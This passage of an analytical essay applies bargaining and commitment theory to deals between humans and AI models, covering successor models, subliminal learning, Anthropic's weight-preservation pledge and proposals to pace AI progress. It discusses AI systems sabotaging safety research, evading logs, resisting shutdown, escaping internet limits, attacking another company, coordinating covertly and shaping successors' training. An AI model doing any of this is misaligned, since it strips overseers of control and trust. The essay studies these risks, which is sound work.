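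Ikenberry, by contrast, argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO at the end of the Cold War partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit Soviet weakness. Both accounts could be true, since Soviet leaders may have trusted those institutions more than they should have. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and historians still dispute what American officials promised in 1990 about expansion. NATO's rules gave Germany and France a say in allied decisions but gave the Soviet Union none. If institutions do restrain a strong state, they mainly protect their members.

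### Rulers who bound themselves at home

Fearon's gunslingers had no sheriff. Within a country, a ruler can sometimes help to create one.

The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast make this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Lenders were wary of the Stuart kings, who could borrow money and then refuse to repay it, as Charles II did when he suspended payments to his bankers in 1672. In 1688–89 Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary on terms that barred the crown from levying taxes or suspending laws without Parliament's consent. North and Weingast argue that these limits, and Parliament's demonstrated ability to remove a king, gave lenders good reason to expect repayment. The government borrowed far more in the 1690s than it had before, so the crown became more powerful by losing some of its freedom.

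The economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that the interest rates the government paid stayed high for decades and followed wars more closely than constitutional reforms. If so, lenders took much longer to trust the new arrangement than the original argument implies. The crown also did not bind itself voluntarily. William had arrived with a Dutch army and wanted English money for his war with France, so Parliament could set conditions.

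*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, models a similar problem behind extensions of the vote. A rich elite governs, and the poor can threaten revolution only at certain moments, such as a depression. The elite can offer to share its wealth, but the poor know that the offer will lapse when the unrest passes. Suppose dangerous unrest comes in one year out of five and the elite gives up a tenth of national income each time. The poor then receive an average of 2% a year. They would be better off with a parliament they helped elect, even if it transferred only 3% every year. The vote makes the concession believable because it gives the poor some control over future taxes. Powell finds the same mechanism here as in preventive war.

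Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming to prevent a revolution. But the act left most working men without a vote, and many historians explain the next extension, in 1867, largely by competition between the parties. The elite did not give up control all at once in either year. Perhaps it could safely bind itself because each step was small.

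### When the strong walk away

A sceptic would say that strong states keep rules only while the rules suit them. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions such as NATO limit a dominant state. Ikenberry himself notes that after 1945 the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as possible.

The monetary system that the United States had helped design was a test of this. The United States had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, but by 1971 those governments held far more dollars than U.S. gold reserves could cover. On 15 August, President Nixon ended the exchange and put a 10% surcharge on imports, without consulting his allies. In December the leading economies agreed on new exchange rates and he lifted the surcharge, but by 1973 the major currencies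 were floating. The United States broke its promise when keeping it became expensive, but the International Monetary Fund and NATO both survived, and it still had to negotiate with its partners over what came next.

The break under President Trump goes much further. GZERO Media's *How the US went from global cop to king of the jungle* (2026) lists withdrawals from international agreements, new tariffs and the lapse of important arms control treaties. Meduza's *Трамп разрушает прежний мир — и возвращает его в XIX век* (2026) summarises in Russian an essay for *The Atlantic* by Robert Kagan of the Brookings Institution. Kagan describes a "grand bargain" after 1945 in which allies accepted American dominance because they trusted the United States not to exploit it. He argues that the United States abandoned this order by choice, while it could still have upheld it, which is what sceptics would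 expect.

Defenders of the institutions have some evidence too. In *Liberal World*, written after Trump's first election, Deudney and Ikenberry accepted that the order's leading patrons had chosen to undermine it, but still called it resilient. By Kagan's own account, it lasted about eight decades. Leaving it also did damage. In *The Broken Economic Order*, Crebo-Rediker expects the next American president to inherit damaged alliances and weakened institutions, and thinks the old economic system can't be restored.

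But the loss from leaving falls largely on later governments, so it does less to deter the leader who decides to leave. In the example above, a loss of 1.6 was just enough to prevent war. If that leader bears only a quarter of it, the effective loss is 0.4. Waiting is then worth 5.32 to the declining side, so it fights. Institutions may restrain a strong state for a long time, but a weaker state should not stake its survival on them unless the people who could break the rules would bear the loss themselves.

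### What could bind an AI

An AI system growing stronger could also gain by binding itself, since humans might otherwise shut it down early. The proposals differ in what would make the AI keep its side of the arrangement if it changed its mind.

**Property and contract rights.** *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving AIs the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. If an AI can own nothing and enforce no agreement, it gains little from peace with humans, and each side has reason to strike first. With these rights, the two sides could trade in many small steps. Cheating on any one trade would gain little and put all the later ones at risk.

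In the running example, the declining side would wait instead of attacking only if trade added at least 16% to every later pie and a fight would end that trade. If trade added 20% for only five rounds after the shift and then stopped, waiting would be worth 5.70, and the declining side would fight. The arrangement therefore depends on humans having something to sell for a long time. Mohseni's argument about leverage suggests that humans might not have this once AI systems could do the same work themselves. The rights would also let an AI accumulate wealth, which it could turn into power.

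**A place in democratic institutions.** Goldstein suggests making AI systems citizens of existing democracies, or helping them build their own democratic state. He cites the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. AI systems strongly loyal to one human country might also be less likely to unite against humans.

The English and British cases suggest that sharing real control over laws and taxes is more convincing than promising good treatment. But AIs can be copied, so in a country with 50 million human voters, a company could run 60 million copies of one model, and if each copy had a vote, the copies would win every election. Ikenberry's constitutional bargain works because losers expect their losses to be limited and temporary, and human voters could not expect that here. A fixed cap on AI representation, such as a tenth of the seats, would avoid this outcome, but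 it would leave a very powerful AI with much less influence than it could take by force, so the AI might not respect the cap for long.

Humans would need a voice in the AI's decisions as well. American allies could follow debates in Congress and lobby its members. The nearest equivalents would be for the AI to reason in a form humans could read and to need their consent for major decisions. Goldstein points out that AI systems are hard to interpret, so humans cannot yet rely on seeing a change in an AI's policy before it happens.

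**Limits that humans can inspect and enforce.** West Germany's neighbours did not have to guess at its intentions, because its army was part of an allied command and allied troops were on its soil. An AI could similarly agree to run only on computers that humans control, to let them log its actions, and to get their permission before using money or reaching outside systems. If these limits work, they hold whatever the AI wants. But an AI that secretly evaded the logging would appear restrained when it was not.

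| Arrangement | What holds the AI to it | If its goals change | If it no longer needs humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and contract rights | The value of future trade, and courts | Holds if its new goals still benefit from trade | Fails unless courts can still enforce judgments against it |
| A place in democratic institutions | The influence it would lose by breaking the rules | Holds if it can get enough of what it wants by legal means | Fails unless humans can enforce the results |
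| Limits that humans can inspect and enforce | Human control of the computers and permissions | Holds | Holds while humans keep that control |

Giving AI systems rights and political influence could still help secure the limits, since an AI that benefits from an arrangement has less reason to try to escape it. But the timing matters. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty only as it accepted restrictions on its forces. If AI systems received wealth and votes before humans could reliably inspect them, they could use both to prevent inspection from ever being introduced.

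## Can an AI model bind its more capable successors to its deals?

One AI may accept a limit on its power that a different AI later has to respect. If a model agrees in March to stop sabotaging safety research, and its developers deploy a more capable model in December, the agreement protects the developers only if the new model keeps it too. The old model also faces a risk, because humans may forget what they owe it once it is gone.

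### Three kinds of successor

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. A later system may have the same weights as the model that made the deal, an altered version of them, or entirely new ones.

| Later system | What it shares with the model that made the deal | What could carry the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights in a new conversation | Everything except the memory of the negotiation | A note in the prompt | The model cannot tell whether the note is genuine |
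| A further-trained descendant | Most of its knowledge and habits | Training on documents about the deal | Later training may weaken the promise |
| A newly trained model | Perhaps some data and training methods | The same documents, added to its training data | It may know about the promise without accepting it |

Redwood Research suggests letting the model end the negotiation by writing a short summary, which developers would place at the start of its later conversations. But anyone who writes the model's prompts could forge this summary. If the model knew a signal that only a copy of itself would recognise, it could include the signal to make the summary harder to forge, though it could also use such signals to coordinate sabotage.

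Redwood Research thinks the best option is probably to train the model on documents about the deal, as in its proposed deal with CoCo-Q. However, the developers are a party to the deal and would control what the model remembers of it, so they could leave out a clause. The training might also fail to make the model remember the deal. Redwood Research warns that a model might agree to a deal in one conversation and not believe in another that it had.

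A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from one unchanged model in June and August, and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one was exactly the same. The company that hosts a model can change the software around it, and users may not notice.

A model may also not regard a copy of itself as the same party. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five openly available models about another system with identical weights, memory and goals, and asked whether that system was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will treat a copy's promise as its own, though it might still keep the promise, as people often do with promises a colleague made.

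### Would a successor serve the old model's goals?

Redwood Research considers three ways a successor might advance an earlier misaligned model's goals, each of which affects promises differently. The two models might happen to have the same goals, the successor might reward the earlier model for its help, or the earlier model might shape the successor's training.

Redwood Research doubts that two misaligned models would share goals by chance, and adds that many early models may not know what they would want after careful reflection. One reader of its proposal objected that an AI unsure of its own values might still expect other AIs to reach the same values on reflection.

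Shared goals would not make a successor keep its predecessor's promises to humans. Suppose a model with a 1% chance of taking over accepts a secure 3% of all resources, and its successor has exactly the same goals but a 30% chance of taking over. If both value resources in proportion to their amount, the successor expects ten times as much from a takeover as from the deal, so it would break the promise to pursue those same goals. A successor with different goals might be easier to hold to the deal if it wanted something that humans could provide with few resources.

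To reward the earlier model, the successor would have to be misaligned, win, and then see a reason to return help it had already received. If the chances of these were 50%, 30% and 10%, the earlier model would have a 1.5% chance of being rewarded. It would do better to accept an equally large human offer, even if it thought that offer had only a 10% chance of being genuine. Redwood Research mentions a more speculative possibility, that an early model might cooperate with early models elsewhere because its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. This relies on disputed philosophical assumptions.

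A successor might honor its predecessor's deals with humans so that humans will make deals with it later. It has this incentive only while it needs human trust, and only if humans hold one model responsible for what another promised. A new model could reasonably object that it never agreed to those deals.

The earlier model could influence a successor most directly by helping to train it. How much it could do would depend on its role, which might range from scoring the successor's answers to running the whole training process. Redwood Research thinks this would usually be a poor option for the earlier model. Its developers failed to align it even though they worked openly and could test the results, whereas it would have to work in secret with less feedback. It may also not know which values to pass on. It could instead try to make the successor loyal to it, but that would be hard to do covertly.

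Hao and Ho tested whether models would want to do this. They took several ideas of what "I" means, such as the model's weights, its current conversation, its family of models, its goal or its preferences, and trained versions of the five models on 1,200 short dialogues for each idea. They removed wishes and value judgements from the dialogues. The models then had to choose what kind of successor to build.

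| What the model had learned to call "I" | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the old model first | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its family of models | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |
| Its current conversation | 10% | 4% | 86% |

The models answered multiple-choice questions about imagined situations and did not control real training runs. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and did not test whether the effect persisted after further training. Still, the experiment shows that a small amount of training on descriptions of the self can change a model's answers about which successor it would build. The answers from models without this training are reassuring, although a scheming model might give the same ones. *Alignment Pretraining*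 (2026) includes a harder question, in which the model can pass on its own values while making the successor look aligned to evaluators.

If a model could write a promise into its successor's training, it could also write in its own goals, so humans should not give it that power just to make a deal last. Instead, the model could propose training documents, and humans could check them and do the training themselves.

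### What passes between models

Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, so some traits might pass to a successor without anyone intending it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
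2. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat", though it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared starting weights. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

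Later work has found some transfer between different models, usually much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while one built on Llama, a different model family, named them in a few percent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many versions of the experiment on small models. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

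The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found it after training all the weights of a small model. Preferences passed more consistently in their experiments when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, a common way to train one model from another. With that method, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

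Other traits can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters by learning from a teacher model's answers to general instructions. In the best version, its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model reached 9.5%, while its comparison model reached 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that trait signals in number lists also carried over between two variants of one model family, but more weakly.

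A further-trained descendant is therefore the most likely to pick up hidden traits, and a newly trained model of another design is the least likely. These experiments concern preferences and skills, and none tested whether a model would keep an agreement. A model can pick up a fondness for cats from number lists without understanding why the teacher had it. A promise has to specify the parties and what each must do, and the successor has to keep it even when it would gain by breaking it. Hidden transfer is more useful to a misaligned model trying to spread its goals than to humans who want a contract to last.

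Standards do not always carry over from one version of a released model to the next. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same research papers and told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The sample was small, but no change in the instructions moved either version's acceptance rate by more than 25 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same product name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

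Some evidence suggests that models' values are becoming more stable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured the values that several families of models express and found that later and larger Qwen models gave more tightly clustered answers, possibly because developers have become better at training a consistent character. The result is little evidence about hidden goals, which a model would not reveal in a questionnaire.

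These differences matter even if a successor accepts the deal, because most promises need interpretation. A model that promised not to sabotage safety research might count a deliberately weak experiment as sabotage, while its successor might not. Developers could reduce this problem by seeking promises about specific acts, such as never altering a monitoring log.

### How states inherit promises

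Governments replace each other too, yet their treaties and debts usually survive. International law treats the state as the party to an agreement, so a new government inherits the old one's obligations. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later, and the next government cancelled many of his acts. Britain disputed the cancellations, and the American chief justice, William Howard Taft, arbitrated the case in 1923. He held that Tinoco's government could bind the country, although he rejected Britain's main claims for other reasons.

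Legal doctrine alone does not make governments pay. In 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the debts of tsarist Russia, and foreign lenders could not force them to pay. France obtained a settlement of $400 million only in the 1990s. Most new governments do pay, because they need new loans, trade and the cooperation of other states, and because they inherit property abroad that creditors can sometimes seize. Many citizens and officials also remain after a change of government, and they bear the cost of a default.

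A new AI model inherits nothing that a creditor could take away if it broke its predecessor's promises. Its developers give it computing power and work to do whether or not its predecessor kept its word. They could make its freedom depend on the predecessor's conduct, but humans would then be enforcing the deal, which they could do only while they controlled the new model. A model that no longer needed humans could repudiate the old promise with fewer consequences than the Bolsheviks faced for repudiating the tsarist debt.

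Even within one country, a government cannot always bind the next one. Powell notes that one Congress cannot bind another, since a later Congress can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. American courts protect contracts more than they protect ordinary laws. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not cancel the promise in a government bond, though it awarded the bondholder no damages because he had not shown a loss. No similar court exists to hold a new AI model to a deal its predecessor made.

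### Deals that finish before the successor arrives

Some deals avoid the problem because the AI finishes its part before its developers replace it. Humans then have what the AI promised them, whatever later models do.

| What humans buy | When they can check it | Does it depend on later models? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the model is misaligned | Usually at once | No |
| The location of security holes | At once, though the list may be incomplete | No |
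| Months of honest safety research | Perhaps years later | Not for the work itself, but hidden flaws could affect how developers train later models |
| A promise not to attempt a takeover | Only while humans can watch the model | Yes, if they want later models to keep it |

If a model cannot bind its successors, the best thing for humans to buy from it is proof that it is misaligned. In the story of CoCo-Q, a demonstration would have warned the company before it deployed CoCo-R, and CoCo-R would not have had to honour anything. But the demonstration has to convince sceptics. A model might confess because its training data is full of stories about AI confessions, so humans would want to see it do something that an aligned model would not or could not do.

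Humans also remain exposed to a model's successor after completing a deal with that model. Knowing that the first model was misaligned makes them more cautious about the next, but they still have to find out whether it is misaligned too.

### A stake in human control

Delayed payment also gives a model reason to help humans against its successors. A model that expects payment in ten years loses the money if another AI takes over before then.

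But the stake gives a successor no such reason unless the successor also cares about the payment. Suppose humans owe the earlier model 3% of all resources, and the successor has a 10% chance of taking over. Ignoring doubts about payment and the damage a fight would do, a successor with different goals would want at least 10% for itself. A successor with the same goals would count the promised 3% as a gain for its own side and might accept another 7%. Humans would give up 13% in the first case and 10% in the second. Giving every generation a separate stake would soon become expensive, especially as each model's chance of taking over grew.

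The stake works better as a reason for the earlier model to act now. Before its developers replace it, it can report weaknesses in the company's security, help design tests for the successor, and reveal any attempt to influence the successor's training. All of these lower the successor's chance of taking over, which reduces what humans would have to offer it in any later deal.

### Training successors to honour deals

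Unlike an outgoing government, developers can train their model's successor. They could include earlier deals in its training data and reward it for keeping them. The earlier model's promise would then be partly the developers' own, because it would hold only if they did this training well.

If developers could reliably train a model to keep its predecessor's promises, they could perhaps also train it not to want a takeover, and then they would hardly need the promises. This is a reasonable objection, but it may be easier to train a model to keep a few specific commitments than to have good values in general. Developers can test whether a model leaves monitoring logs alone more easily than whether it cares about people. A scheming successor could still pass such tests and wait for a chance to break the deal, so developers should still monitor a model they have trained to keep one.

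Training successors could do more to secure the human side of the deal. When a payment comes due, AI systems may be managing the company's accounts or advising the trustees who hold the money. A retired model is more likely to be paid if the developers have trained those systems to respect debts to earlier models. Before agreeing, an early model could look for evidence of this, such as a published policy or a record of payments to its own predecessors. It would still be relying on the developers, who could change the training later without telling it.

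### Anthropic's promise to retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic made a promise that spans generations of its models. It committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least the company's lifetime. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep a report on each. Part of the motive was safety, because some Claude models had tried to avoid shutdown in tests, according to The Decoder.

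In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but it asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models. In response, Anthropic adopted a standard procedure and published a page of guidance for users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Researchers had once offered donations to get Opus 3 to drop its objections to a task. Anthropic kept the model available after its retirement because it was popular, but has not promised the same for later models and does not commit to acting on every preference a model expresses.

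These promises are small compared with what a misaligned model might want, and Anthropic asked for nothing in return. They matter for deals because they preserve the model that humans made the deal with. If humans owed a retired model money, they could restart it, tell it that the payment had arrived and ask how to spend it. Keeping the weights also allows the later checks that delayed payment depends on. For the retired model, at least, a deal would have to carry over only to the same weights in a new conversation, which is easier than binding a newly trained successor.

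Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce its commitment to preserve model weights. The company's *Model deprecations* page still listed the commitment in August 2026, but the company could change the policy, and the minimum period ends if the company closes. If a company had a 5% chance of closing in any year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A deal that paid out after the company closed would need someone else to hold a copy of the weights, with the legal right and the money to run the model.

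## Can developers remove the problem by controlling the pace of capability gains?

A promise made by one model is hard to pass on to the next model partly because the next may be much stronger. Developers could try to keep each gain in capability small. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own more capable successors.

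Declining states usually cannot slow a rival's growth without attacking it, but AI developers decide for themselves when to train the next model. By the end of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for limits on the pace of progress, though they were reluctant to slow down much unless their competitors did too.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

In *Bargaining over Power* (2011), the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux asks why a rising state doesn't agree to limit its rise. He shows that if both sides know the odds and can negotiate over the sources of their strength, a shift in power never leads to war. States have sometimes limited their power by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes.

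In the running example, where war destroys a fifth of every pie and δ is 0.9, a jump in the rising side's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.7 leads to war. If the rising side agrees to stop at 0.5, it can demand only 0.4 of each later pie. The declining side then gets the whole first pie and 0.6 of each later one, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, the same as fighting. The rising side gets 3.6 instead of the 1.6 it would expect from war today, so it gains by giving up part of its growth.

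Chadefaux argues that if war happens anyway, something must have made these negotiations impossible or not worthwhile. He points to third parties, domestic politics, and sources of power that also have other uses. All of these apply to AI. A company that holds its model back may lose ground to competitors, and politicians may not want to slow an industry that is making their country richer. The skills that would help an AI win a conflict, such as programming and planning, are also the ones customers pay for.

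Goldstein takes examples of dangerous sudden shifts in power from Jack Levy, including Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. Levy also suggests that leaders treat the speed of a rival's growth as a sign of how powerful it will become. Slower AI progress might therefore ease people's fears about how capable AI will become, even though slow progress can eventually reach the same level.

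### How slow is slow enough?

Spreading the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 over five rounds kept the peace in the earlier example, but only because the two sides were fairly impatient. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, an endless series of pies is worth 100, and fighting at once is worth 0.64 × 100 = 64 to the declining side. The declining side fights because waiting would give it five whole pies and then 0.44 of each later one, which together are worth about 46.7.

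Peace requires a rise slow enough that a pie at its end is worth at most 0.36/0.56, or about 0.64, of a pie today. The 0.36 is the share of each pie left after the declining side takes as much as it would get from war, and the 0.56 is the share the rising side can demand once its rise is complete. With δ at 0.99, the rise has to last at least 44 rounds, or 22 years if a round is six months. Splitting the same rise into smaller, more frequent releases would hardly help, because the declining side cares about how soon its losses arrive.

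The rise has to be slower still if a fight would destroy less. The table uses the same rise, from 0.2 to 0.7 in equal steps.

| Value a fight would destroy | Largest jump in one round that very patient sides can absorb | Rounds needed if δ is 0.9 | Rounds needed if δ is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 percentage points | 5 | 44 |
| 5% | 5.3 percentage points | 11 | 116 |
| 2% | 2.0 percentage points | 15 | 155 |

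The bottom row is closest to the case where humans can still shut a model down with little loss. All of these figures assume, as in the original example, that the declining side makes the offers.

Developers could limit how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it improves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. If an AI that now has a 20% chance of winning a fight with humans could never get above 45%, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, a bargain would remain possible however fast the AI improved. If the fight would destroy only 5%, the ceiling would have to be about 25%. Nobody can measure these chances, so a real ceiling would have to be based on something else, such as test results,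 and might be set at the wrong level.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow down for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. A year or two is far less than the bargaining model requires, but that model assumes the two sides' goals will still conflict when the rise is over. If developers managed to align their models in the extra time, there would be much less to bargain about. If they did not, the delay would only have postponed the danger.

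### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei thinks AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. In November he proposed a waiting period, which the blogger and mathematician Olle Häggström discusses in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Developers would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait.

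Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human involvement, which he says AI cannot yet do and would be dangerous for any company to try. The law therefore needs a line somewhere in between. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that the limits that hold in war are usually conspicuous ones, such as a shoreline. A fixed number of days is a more conspicuous line than a cap on the share of research done by AI.

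A 90-day wait would limit the cycle of models helping to build their successors to about four rounds a year, however quickly the models worked. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year.

A waiting period before developers can use a new model for research would delay the next model by less than the length of the wait, because developers could keep using older models in the meantime. Suppose the next model needs research that would take people 360 days on their own. The newest model speeds this up tenfold, and the one before it twofold. The work takes 36 days without a waiting period, about 47 days with a 14-day wait, and 108 days with a 90-day wait.

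Häggström makes a calculation that is deliberately generous to Anthropic. If six more generations remain before humans lose control, and no progress happens during the waits, waiting 14 days per generation would delay that loss by 84 days. On the same assumptions, the wait that Amodei wants required by law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. That is roughly the extra year that he says would matter, but neither wait would stop all progress.

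According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal, Anthropic's wait does not apply to safety work. The exemption is reasonable because the extra time is meant for safety research, but safety work overlaps with capabilities work. For example, a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably may make it both safer and better at research.

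### The fear that others will not slow down

Slowing down involves a second commitment problem, this time among humans. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but fear that its competitors will keep going if it slows down. Governments have the same fear about each other. If one company slows down and the others don't, AI systems as a group gain power almost as fast as before.

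Anthropic's safety policy shows how the fear of falling behind competitors can weaken a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had loosened the policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement says competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. A company that privately favours slowing down is more likely to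 do it if it knows its competitors favour it too.

OpenAI did slow down alone, though briefly. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said in November that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for others when its own systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence that it would let itself fall behind competitors for years to prevent a danger that had not yet appeared.

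Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

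On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is using the time to strengthen security and has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related teams. Smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

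A six-week delay matters because the leading AI developers are close together. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than a year. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay. If Chinese developers did not slow down, and a 90-day wait with every generation delayed American developers by the full 90 days each time, the waits could use up the whole American lead over China in two to four generations.

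As with states, the fear of retaliation can keep companies cooperating only if neither can win permanently by cheating. Suppose two equally matched companies each gain 3 per quarter if both go slowly and 1 if both race. A company that races in secret gains 6 per quarter until the other finds out. With a discount factor of 0.97 per quarter, going slowly forever is worth 100 to each. If the other finds out after one quarter and both then race, cheating is worth about 38, so neither cheats.

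Now suppose the quarter of secret racing might give the cheat a permanent lead, worth 6 in every later quarter. Cheating is the better choice if the chance of this is above about 38%. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead more plausible, because a company whose models are better at research can use them to pull further ahead. An agreement to go slowly is therefore easiest to keep before AI can do most of the research, while others can still overcome a short lead.

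A lead that nobody could overturn would revive the older danger of preventive war between states. A government that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance might attack the rival's data centres first, for the same reasons Israel attacked Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981.

### Who opposes slowing down

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from President Trump as the main obstacles. The White House did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI had postponed its offering while it worked on safety.

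David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. This is a serious objection to rules that cover every developer, but a weaker one to a waiting period that applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, which few small companies build. Ya Libnan also notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

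Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. In the bargaining model, companies would be giving power to a government that could not easily commit to using it only for safety. Narrow legal powers and court review would reduce this risk but also slow the regulator's response to a sudden jump in capability.

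According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after the November announcement. This suggests that a short delay need not frighten investors, but one morning's trading is not enough to establish why the shares rose. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or expected the proposed laws to favour large companies, as Sacks alleges they would.

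Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Häggström compares Amodei's proposal to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, even if its competitors don't. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in the autumn of 2026, and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin published replies.

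In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop to AI development for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes powerful AI can be built safely, or of why Anthropic would notice in time if that belief were false.

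Their disagreement depends mainly on how much one company's restraint changes what the others do. If competitors would simply take its place, a company that stops loses its influence and gives the world very little extra time. If stopping would shock governments into acting, it could be worth far more than six weeks of delay. OpenAI's pauses are a poor test of this, because they were short and the company meant to resume. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Competition for staff could therefore put some pressure on the companies to show restraint.

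### Checking that rivals have slowed

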